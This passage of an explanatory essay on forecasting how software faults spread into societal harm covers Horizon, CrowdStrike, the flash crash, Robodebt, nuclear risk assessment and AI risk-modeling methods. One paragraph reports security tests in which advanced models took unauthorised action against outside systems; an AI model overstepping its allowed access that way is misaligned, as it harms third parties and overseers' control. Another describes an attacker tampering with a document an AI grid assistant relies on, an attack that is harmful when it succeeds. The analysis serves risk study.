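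Presuming that software is reliable can do a lot of harm even when faults are rare. Suppose that each year theft causes a large shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and a bug causes a similar shortfall in another one in 1,000. The software works properly in 99.9% of branches, but without other evidence, a shortfall is only 50% likely to mean theft. A court that presumes the software is reliable ignores the shortfalls caused by the bug, so theft looks almost certain.

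The Post Office Horizon inquiry found that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. Some of those affected went to prison or became bankrupt. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry reported, although it considered the true number affected almost impossible to establish. According to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*, the inquiry's report links the scandal to at least 13 probable suicides.

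A second version of Horizon, which the Post Office used from 2010 to 2017, also produced false losses, but the Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions in England and Wales in 2013. That institutional change made a bug much less likely to give a postmaster a criminal record, though it could still cost her money.

About 555 claimants eventually sued, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of about 100 prosecutions brought by a government department with the Post Office's support remain unfinished. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports concern that regulators may be unable to investigate the lawyers involved properly. The government asked for views on the presumption about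 computers in January 2025, but the presumption still applied later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that one feature was defined as having 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Testers missed the mismatch because their test files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. Four earlier updates worked for the same reason. On July 19, 2024, a new file required a particular value for the 21st input, and computers crashed when the software tried to read it.

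Those four successes were no evidence about the 21st input, but CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company relied partly on them when it judged the new file safe to release.

CrowdStrike detected the fault and used its authority to stop the release, withdrawing the file after 78 minutes. Computers that came online later were safe, but the withdrawal did not fix machines that had already crashed, and someone had to repair each of them by hand.

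A staged release would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it did not do this for the small files that help detect new attacks, since any delay could leave customers exposed. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

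Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. The effects were still broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025), members of the US Congress described grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems, and cited the insurer Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. One member noted that another security company, Symantec, had begun releasing updates gradually after a similar failure in 2007.

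*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it examined. Most of the affected hospital services were back within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours. The study measured whether systems responded over the internet, so it could not show how many patients were harmed or whether staff had found a way to keep working.

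Preparation seems to have helped limit the harm in finance. *CrowdStrike outage*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found "minimal consumer harm" among customers of the firms it regulates. Firms that had identified their most important services, and what those services depended on, could restore them first. But some affected firms also supplied services to others, which spread the disruption. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows software was back online by July 29, ten days after the faulty update.

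### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within the hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by staff of the two US market regulators, focused on a large automated sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of one of the regulators, puts the sale at 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. Investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers.

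The program's rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The higher volume made the program sell faster, even though few people wanted to keep what it sold. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

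One second after that burst of trading, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and by 3 p.m. most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

The exchanges then cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those before the crash. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the cancelled trades involved 286 securities. Few institutions can undo a mistake this thoroughly, and even here someone who had sold at half the earlier price still took the loss.

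The case may not have involved a local failure. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a finance blog, quotes the exchange operator CME, which defended the sale as legitimate and said it made up less than 9% of the volume traded while it was under way. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. Of the four cases, this one fits Perrow's theory best, because the program followed its instructions and the damage came from how it interacted with other fast traders in a volatile market.

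### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Its formula took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then correctly claimed unemployment benefit for six months. The formula would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the person would appear to have been earning while on benefits.

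The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described how the burden of proof shifted to welfare recipients. Officials had previously checked income discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, they asked recipients to explain the discrepancies, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. People who could not find old payslips, or never saw the letter, could be given a debt based on their averaged income.

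Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that the averaging was not lawful under existing legislation. From 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney cancelled several debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher forum, but it continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other recipients could not easily use them, and the appeals helped almost no one beyond the few people who made them.

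The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. When that court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Tight coupling does not explain which of these failures lasted. The flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage unfolded too quickly for people to intervene at first, but both were mostly over within days. Officials had years to stop Robodebt, and the Post Office had two decades to correct its mistake. The owner of a crashed computer can see the fault and wants it fixed, whereas a false debt looks like a real one and the organisation collecting it has little reason to check. Forecasters should therefore ask who can see a fault and whether they gain or lose by stopping it. But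 four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since faults that institutions absorb quietly rarely lead to public inquiries.

### Reactions that do more harm than the fault

People's reactions can also spread harm to places the fault never reached. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how this happens. News of an event passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom may strengthen or weaken the message. Heavy coverage, open disagreement between experts and dramatic images tend to strengthen it. People then change their behaviour, which can cause lost sales, lawsuits or stigma, and these effects can reach other companies and regions.

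A 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, is a standard example. Scrap collectors opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the radioactive material inside killed four people and contaminated about 249. Over 100,000 residents went for screening. Hotels elsewhere turned away people from Goiânia, and buyers avoided the region's products, even those that had never been near the material. These reactions may have caused more economic harm than the contamination did.

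The same thing could make S true at the benefits offices. Suppose they serve 300,000 eligible people and a newspaper reports the model's errors. If 4% of them don't renew their claims because they expect a rejection, 12,000 people lose their payments, compared with the 2,400 the fault could affect directly. The agency could do even more damage by freezing every payment for six weeks while staff recheck old files.

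As well as amplification, Kasperson and colleagues described attenuation, in which people pay too little attention to a risk. This happened with Horizon, where the Post Office spent years dismissing correct complaints. In January 2024, more than four years after the High Court had ruled on the software, the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* caused a public outcry. Within five months, Parliament had passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. In this case, a stronger public reaction reduced the harm, so an agency that hides a fault to prevent panic may be removing one of its best protections against harm.

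### What officials expect from AI

Financial officials now worry that AI could disrupt many firms through a common cause. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, warned that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and undermine confidence across markets. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey was especially concerned that the financial system relies on a few technology suppliers.

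This warning rests partly on observed events. Martin mentions security tests in which advanced models took unauthorised action against outside systems, and says companies such as Microsoft are releasing more security fixes. But when Martin wrote in September 2026, attackers had not widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws. The simultaneous disruption is a projection, as is the worst case in the UK's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite financial data, systems take years to restore and customers rush to withdraw their money. Planners use such scenarios to test whether they could cope, so including one in a plan is not evidence that it is likely.

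AI could also cause outages without any attackers. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* points out that if AI finds many more flaws, firms will have to install fixes much faster, which increases the risk of errors and outages across connected systems. Suppose a bank installs 2,000 fixes a year and one in 10,000 causes a serious outage. The bank should expect one such outage every five years. If the number of fixes tripled, that would become one about every 20 months, even if staff tested each fix as carefully as before. AI's role here is still a projection, but a rushed CrowdStrike security update has already caused this kind of damage.

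Research on critical infrastructure reaches similar conclusions, mostly from scenarios. Thapa and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps run an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant uses, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator approves it. The mistake strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information. The scenario is useful even if no such event has happened, because it shows where an operator could add a buffer. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving AI systems narrow permissions, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping a way to reverse them.

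Human approval may protect less against AI faults than it appears to. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several fields on how people approve AI recommendations without checking them, ignore warnings when there are too many, and lose track of who is responsible. Detailed explanations can make these problems worse by giving busy staff more to read. The paper's model of how the problems contribute to one another is conceptual and still needs testing.

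An agency can test its own staff without waiting for that research. The benefits offices could mix 50 payslips that the model is known to have wrongly rejected into caseworkers' normal files and count how many of the errors they catch. If they caught 45 in a quiet week and 20 in the week before a deadline, a forecaster who used only the quiet week's figure would expect 10% of the errors to get through, but 60% would get through at the busiest time.

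## Estimating each stage separately

If caseworkers catch 20 of 50 planted errors in a busy week, the agency has measured one stage between the model's fault and a missed payment. It needs separate evidence to estimate how long appeals take and how many claimants send phone photographs. Nuclear engineers have broken risks into stages like this for half a century, and two recent methods adapt their approach to AI.

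### Three levels of nuclear risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment to work out what can go wrong at a power plant, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels:

- **Level 1** estimates how often accidents will damage the reactor core. Analysts start with an initial problem, such as a burst pipe, and draw an event tree that branches each time a safety system works or fails. For each system, they use a fault tree to work backwards to the causes of its failure. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.
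- **Level 2** starts with those accidents and estimates how often radioactivity will escape from the plant, and how much. The answer depends largely on whether the containment structures hold.
- **Level 3** starts with the escaped radioactivity and estimates illness among the public and contamination of land. Wind, rain, evacuation and the number of people living nearby all affect the result.

Each level after the first is conditional on the output of the previous one, and according to NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, only Level 3 estimates the risk to the public. Two plants with identical results at the first two levels could still pose very different risks if only one of them were near a city.

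At the benefits offices, testing the document checker corresponds to Level 1. Level 2 would estimate how often a wrong rejection gets past the caseworkers and stops a payment, and Level 3 would estimate how many people lose money and for how long. The 3% error rate does not measure the risk to claimants, just as the frequency of core damage does not measure the frequency of cancer.

### Three Mile Island

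On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

This was a disaster at Level 1, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. The NRC later estimated that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Most studies have found no clear effect on their health. Inferring mass deaths directly from the melted core would have been a serious mistake.

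The accident had many consequences despite the small release, so it would also have been wrong to estimate them from the release alone. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and around 140,000 people left the area. The NRC stopped licensing new plants for about a year, and the plant's undamaged second reactor stayed shut until 1985. US utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, although orders had already largely stopped because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity.

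These political effects did not depend on a large release. News of the damage and confusing official statements frightened people, and their fear put pressure on politicians and regulators. A Level 3 assessment includes the cost of evacuations but calculates it from the radioactivity released, so even a perfect assessment would have been almost no help in predicting the future of the nuclear industry. Forecasting that would have required a second chain that began with the same core damage and continued through news coverage and regulation.

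The benefits offices have a similar second chain, in which the newspaper story discourages people from renewing their claims. The caseworkers' checks can't stop this, because there is no rejected document to check.

### The Lewis review

The best-known early assessment of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which a team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen produced for the NRC. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's general method but concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, partly because the data were thin and the statistical work was poor. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before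 the accident at Three Mile Island.

By then, US commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time would have been at most 2.5% at a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and at most 22% at one in 2,000. One accident isn't enough to tell which rate was right, especially since the core only partly melted. But people who had seen a range that included both rates would have had less reason to be surprised.

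The study was more successful at finding weak points. It identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, whereas many engineers had worried most about the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human error. An assessment can therefore direct attention to the right stages even when its estimate of the overall probability is unreliable.

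### Pathways through society

Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. AI is harder to assess in this way because nobody can divide a neural network so neatly into parts, and there are few past AI disasters to count. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) keep the nuclear method's causal chains but replace precise frequencies with broad bands. They prefer to cover many risks roughly rather than a few in detail, and defend this as "a mediocre answer to the right question".

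Each chain, or "risk pathway", runs from a feature of an AI system, such as an ability or internet access, to harm to individuals, society or the natural world. Assessors can work forwards from the feature or backwards from the harm. At the benefits offices, someone working backwards would start with 10,000 people who had lost their payments and ask what could have caused the losses. She might think of lost letters, a cause she would probably miss if she started with the document checker. Assessors look for harm from systems that succeed at something people don't want, as well as from systems that fail.

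Assessors can describe what happens between steps by choosing from 26 "propagation operators", named ways for a risk to spread or change. The table applies five of them to the benefits offices.

| Operator | Meaning | Example at the benefits offices |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up to a major one | Thousands of people each lose a payment |
| Correlation | Many related decisions cause harm that tests of single decisions miss | Several agencies use the model, and all of them reject the same person |
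| Compounding | Harm appears only when something else also goes wrong | A rejection leads to an eviction because appeals are slow |
| Entrainment | Using the system creates pressure to keep using it | Offices stop training staff to read payslips |
| External opacity of use | Outsiders can't see how people use the system | Auditors don't know which offices treat rejections as final |

Assessors can also link operators. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a medical AI system makes biased diagnoses, the small harms build up, other healthcare providers adopt similar models, and medical practice adapts to rely on them. Whole groups of patients have worse health as a result.

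The list can help assessors notice routes they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't show how likely those routes are. "Correlation" applies equally to a fault shared by two offices and one shared by forty. Assessors with enough data can model a step mathematically, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect them to rely on structured expert judgement for most steps that involve society.

### Likelihood bands and written reasons

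Assessors give each scenario one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. The highest likelihood level, LL-8, covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest, LL-0, covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. For deaths, the lowest severity level starts at one death and the fifth at 3.5 million. A standard table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

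Broad bands discourage false precision, but uncertainty still multiplies from stage to stage. If assessors know the probability of each of three stages only to within a factor of ten, they know the product only to within a factor of 1,000.

The framework also leans towards caution by recording the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons. If three assessors put P(S|F) at 1%, 5% and 30%, the final record would show the band that contains 30%. This makes sense for deciding which risks to investigate, but a forecaster who wants the most accurate estimate also needs the other two figures.

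The summary can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it shows only the worst scenario for each group of features. A system with twenty serious scenarios could get the same score as a system with one. Readers can see the difference in a separate table that counts the scenarios at each level.

The written record is probably the framework's most useful tool for separating local claims from systemic ones. For every pathway, assessors must write down the main steps, their assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues describe testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. After considering how realistic the test was, an assessor can use that figure as partial evidence for one step, but she needs other evidence for what attackers would do next.

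A record for the benefits offices might include an estimate that caseworkers miss between 10% and 60% of wrong rejections, based on planted payslips in two different weeks, and another that most appeals take under a month, based on one manager's opinion. With the basis for each estimate written down, readers could see which one to check first.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare events are hard to validate, and that judgements become more subjective when assessors consider how a technical capability could cause harm through society. Experts in high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked its structure, but their approval is not evidence that its estimates are accurate. When the paper appeared, the accompanying workbook was still in early user testing.

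### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a method that covers fewer scenarios but produces more precise figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios. For cyberattacks, their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack can be combined in 560 ways, so they keep only the most important.
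2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on statistics and past incidents.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Estimate how attackers' use of an AI model with a given score would change each number.
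6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

The fifth step depends heavily on expert judgement, because no data directly link a benchmark score to the number of successful crimes. Experts might consider the hardest coding task that an imaginary AI model can reliably solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to the model could write a certain type of malware. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

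The team ran a small test of whether expert review catches mistakes. It gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after secretly changing three of them and their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it came from one person, and he might have missed subtler errors.

Choosing how finely to divide a scenario is difficult too. Small stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But if each expert imagines a different way of completing them, the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a stage whole when dividing it would add more error than it removed.

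They combine the estimates with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which events or quantities depend on which others. If an attacker needs both access to a computer and working malware, the network multiplies the probability of access by the probability of working malware given access. If either a deceptive email or a software flaw would provide access, it calculates the chance that at least one works. With independent chances of 30% and 20%, that is 44%. A shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, can be added to the diagram with arrows to several steps. Carlsmith suggested a similar remedy for hidden factors in a chain of premises.

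A computer then runs the calculation many times, each time picking a value for every number from a single expert's ranges and working out the total. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, the runs that use that expert's ranges are therefore pessimistic throughout, and the spread of the results reflects real differences of opinion.

### What the cyber study found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminal groups steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. The study's simple estimate of the annual damage without AI is:

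10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If AI doubled the number of groups and raised their success rate to 8%, the total would be $256 million.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the modeled expected damage. The damage was significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so current ones may be closer to that hypothetical system. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase, and neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

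Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable attackers. One explanation in the study is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another is that some of the baseline estimates had very lopsided ranges, and the new ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the average.

Most of the estimates of AI's effects came from a language model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and they gave estimates only for the scenario about smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

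For the scenario that both Claude and human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences sometimes made the increase in total risk more than ten times as large in the human estimates. If Claude's estimates were also too low for the other eight scenarios, the study may understate the risk in them.

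The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities, and they disagreed more when the imaginary AI system was more capable. Some gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from everyone else's.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They hope publishing specific numbers will help experts find where they disagree. For example, if two experts agree about the chance of success but differ tenfold on the number of criminal groups, they know what to investigate next.

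### Cascades that the method does not cover

SaferAI designed the method for the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method, do not claim that it applies to "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market.

Bayesian networks are harder to use for such risks because their arrows can't form a loop. A network for the benefits offices could show wrong rejections leading to appeals and appeals leading to late payments, but to show late payments leading to more appeals, the modeller would have to draw a separate set of events for each week. She would then need to know how strongly each week affects the next, which is as hard to measure as the reproduction number.

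People's responses are also hard to estimate. The cyber study doesn't model in detail how defenders might improve their security as attackers adopt AI. This may be a reasonable simplification over one year, but over ten years the responses of workers, companies and governments could affect the outcome more than the original change.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also suggests traditional techniques for harm that follows a linear path. For feedback and cascades, it suggests tools such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for missing or unsafe controls as well as broken parts. At the benefits offices, this analysis might show that the only manager who can switch the model off never sees the appeal results.

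The agency could combine these approaches by estimating the fault, the caseworkers' checks and the first wave of appeals as separate stages, then switching to a cascade model once delays start to cause further delays. If the cascade estimate remained very uncertain, the agency could report a wide range for it and keep its precise estimates for the earlier stages.

### Forecasting questions for the benefits offices

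Forecasters can separate the stages without any special software by writing a question for each one. A good question has a date, a threshold and a way of settling the answer that both sides would accept.

| Claim | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Will the model in use on March 1, 2027 wrongly reject at least 20 of 1,000 valid phone photographs of payslips? | Test a random sample of photographs that claimants sent in January |
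| First step of spread, given F | Will the average wait for an appeal exceed 30 days in at least 10 of the 40 offices in May 2027? | Check the offices' appeal records |
| S given F | Will more than 10,000 valid claimants lose payments for over a month between March 1, 2027 and February 29, 2028? | Audit payment records, counting each person once |
| S given not F | The same question as for S given F | The same audit |

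The threshold for F allows for chance. If the true error rate is 3%, a test of 1,000 photographs will find at least 20 errors about 98% of the time.

The question about appeals is an imperfect measure of spread, because waits could also grow if staff were ill. The agency could instead ask whether rejected photographs caused most of the extra appeals. That question would be closer to what the agency wants to know, but someone would have to read the files to answer it.

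P(S|F) should include the chance that the agency quickly repairs the model. If the agency fixes it on March 2, F is still true, because the test concerned the version in use on March 1. The probability of S if nobody repairs the model is a separate estimate and could be much higher.

A forecaster who separates the questions could use test results to update the probability of F next week without having to revise their views on long waits or S given F.

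### Choosing which questions to ask

Some intermediate questions are much more useful than others. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find useful ones. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. The researchers linked questions like these into trees, in which each answer changes the probabilities of later events.

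Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

A question is more informative the more its answer would change a forecaster's estimate. In the benefits offices, for example, suppose a forecaster gives S a 10% chance if F is true, and thinks there is a 30% chance of long waits for appeals. She would raise her estimate of S to 24% if the waits are long and lower it to 4% if they are short. These numbers are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. A question about how well the model reads typed letters would be far less useful, because any answer might leave her estimate close to 10%.

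The nine-fold difference depends on how much eight people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should change them. Nobody can check their final predictions until 2100 unless a catastrophe happens first.

### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

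If F turns out to be false, however, nobody can score a forecast of S given F. When a condition has a 5% chance of coming true, tournament organisers need about 20 such questions, on average, to get one score.

One solution is to ask for P(F) and P(F and S), which organisers can always score, and divide the second by the first to get P(S|F). Answers of 95% and 9.5% imply that P(S|F) is 10%. This works badly when F is unlikely. If P(F) is 2%, answers of 0.2% and 0.4% for P(F and S) imply that P(S|F) is 10% and 20% respectively, but would get almost the same score.

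Even when F is true, one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If S doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 5% gets a better score than one who said 20%, although 20% may have been the more reasonable estimate. It takes many similar cases to tell which forecaster is better, and harm on the scale of S is rare. Forecasters can build a record much faster on technical faults and long queues, which are more common, but that record is weaker evidence of skill at predicting society-wide harm because that requires different knowledge.

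### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer hundreds of these questions in the time an expert takes to answer one. The Forecasting Research Institute compares their accuracy with people's on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions about future events. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that language models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

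The best models are now much newer than GPT-4.5, so they may already match superforecasters on this test. Many of its questions concern economic statistics, share prices and other quantities with long histories, so a strong score is weaker evidence of how well a model would predict the social effects of a new software fault.

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. For example, P(F and S) cannot be higher than P(F), because F is true in every case where both are true. Paleka and colleagues tested language models against rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). The models often broke the rules, and the more consistent models tended to predict more accurately.

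The cyber study found a related problem. Claude sometimes estimated that an AI system would help attackers less if it could do a harder task, even though the instructions said the system could also do all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been influenced by how relevant each task seemed, or that their ranking of the tasks was wrong. Human experts also made odd estimates, and one gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it.

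In another check, SaferAI's researchers had the language model estimate the effects of the same AI systems from their scores on each of two similar benchmarks. The two sets of estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, so the model's inconsistency on harder tasks doesn't mean its answers were random.

The benefits agency could run its own check by asking a language model for P(F), P(S|F) and P(F and S) in separate conversations. If the answers were 95%, 10% and 20%, at least one must be wrong, because the first two imply that the third is 9.5%. Asking for all three together would probably produce numbers that agree, but perhaps only because the model had multiplied the first two.

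Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. A model that answered 95%, 60% and 57% would pass the check even if the appeal records suggested that P(S|F) was closer to 5%.

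## Suspending judgement about consequences while still acting

A forecaster can estimate every stage as well as the records allow and still have no opinion about S, the claim that within a year more than 10,000 valid claimants will lose payments for over a month. The benefits agency can't wait until she forms one, because leaving the model on is also a decision. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can act rationally on a question without a definite answer to it.

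### Four attitudes to S

A caseworker who has never wondered how many people the fault will affect has no belief about S, but that doesn't make her agnostic. Friedman points out in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, yet they had not suspended judgement about it.

Someone who *suspends judgement* about a question has settled, at least for now, on being undecided. Friedman thinks it is too loose to define suspended judgement as considering a question and neither believing nor disbelieving the answer. Suppose a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother served on a jury in 1970, but forgets about it when a plumber calls. He has considered the question and has no belief either way, but he never got as far as suspending judgement.

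People can suspend judgement about a question without knowing all the possible answers. As Friedman argues in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), someone who has never heard of sulphur can still suspend judgement about what the earth's core is made of. Similarly, a forecaster can be undecided about what a new fault will do to society before anyone has listed the outcomes, but she can't give probabilities until she has described at least one outcome.

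A forecaster who gives S a probability of exactly 0.5 has a definite opinion. She thinks S is as likely as a coin landing heads, and if S would cost 100 units, she should be willing to pay up to 50 to prevent it. Ignorance alone doesn't justify that opinion. Suppose she knows nothing about whether forty unrelated agencies answer letters within a month. If she gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, she has to put the chance that all forty do at about one in a trillion. It would be strange to be that confident about agencies she knows nothing about. Friedman has made a similar argument about the shapes of snowflakes.

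An *imprecise probability* is a range of probabilities used instead of a single number, such as the 0.01 to 0.30 that the forecaster calculated for S from her uncertainty about staffing and appeals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. The forecaster definitely believes whatever all the members agree on. Here they agree that S is less likely than a coin landing heads, but disagree about whether it is less likely than a die landing on six.

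| Attitude to S | What the person might say | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered | Nothing | Nothing |
| Suspended judgement | "I've looked into it and I'm undecided" | She neither believes nor denies S |
| Precise probability of 0.5 | "It's as likely as heads" | She should pay up to half the cost of S to prevent it |
| Imprecise probability | "Somewhere between 1% and 30%" | She should accept any choice that is best across the whole range |

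In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), the philosopher James Joyce argues that unspecific evidence calls for an unspecific opinion, so even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power should sometimes have a range of probabilities.

People's choices sometimes fit a range of probabilities better than a single number. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. This doesn't show that the preferences are rational, and people may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

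Some philosophers identify suspended judgement with a middling probability or a wide range of probabilities. Del Rio argues in *Suspending belief in credal accounts* that every account of this kind faces serious problems, such as ruling out suspension in cases where it is reasonable. It is safer to treat suspending judgement and estimating a probability as separate attitudes that one person can hold together. The forecaster can be undecided about whether S will happen and also think that its probability is between 0.01 and 0.30.

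### What an undecided person can't say

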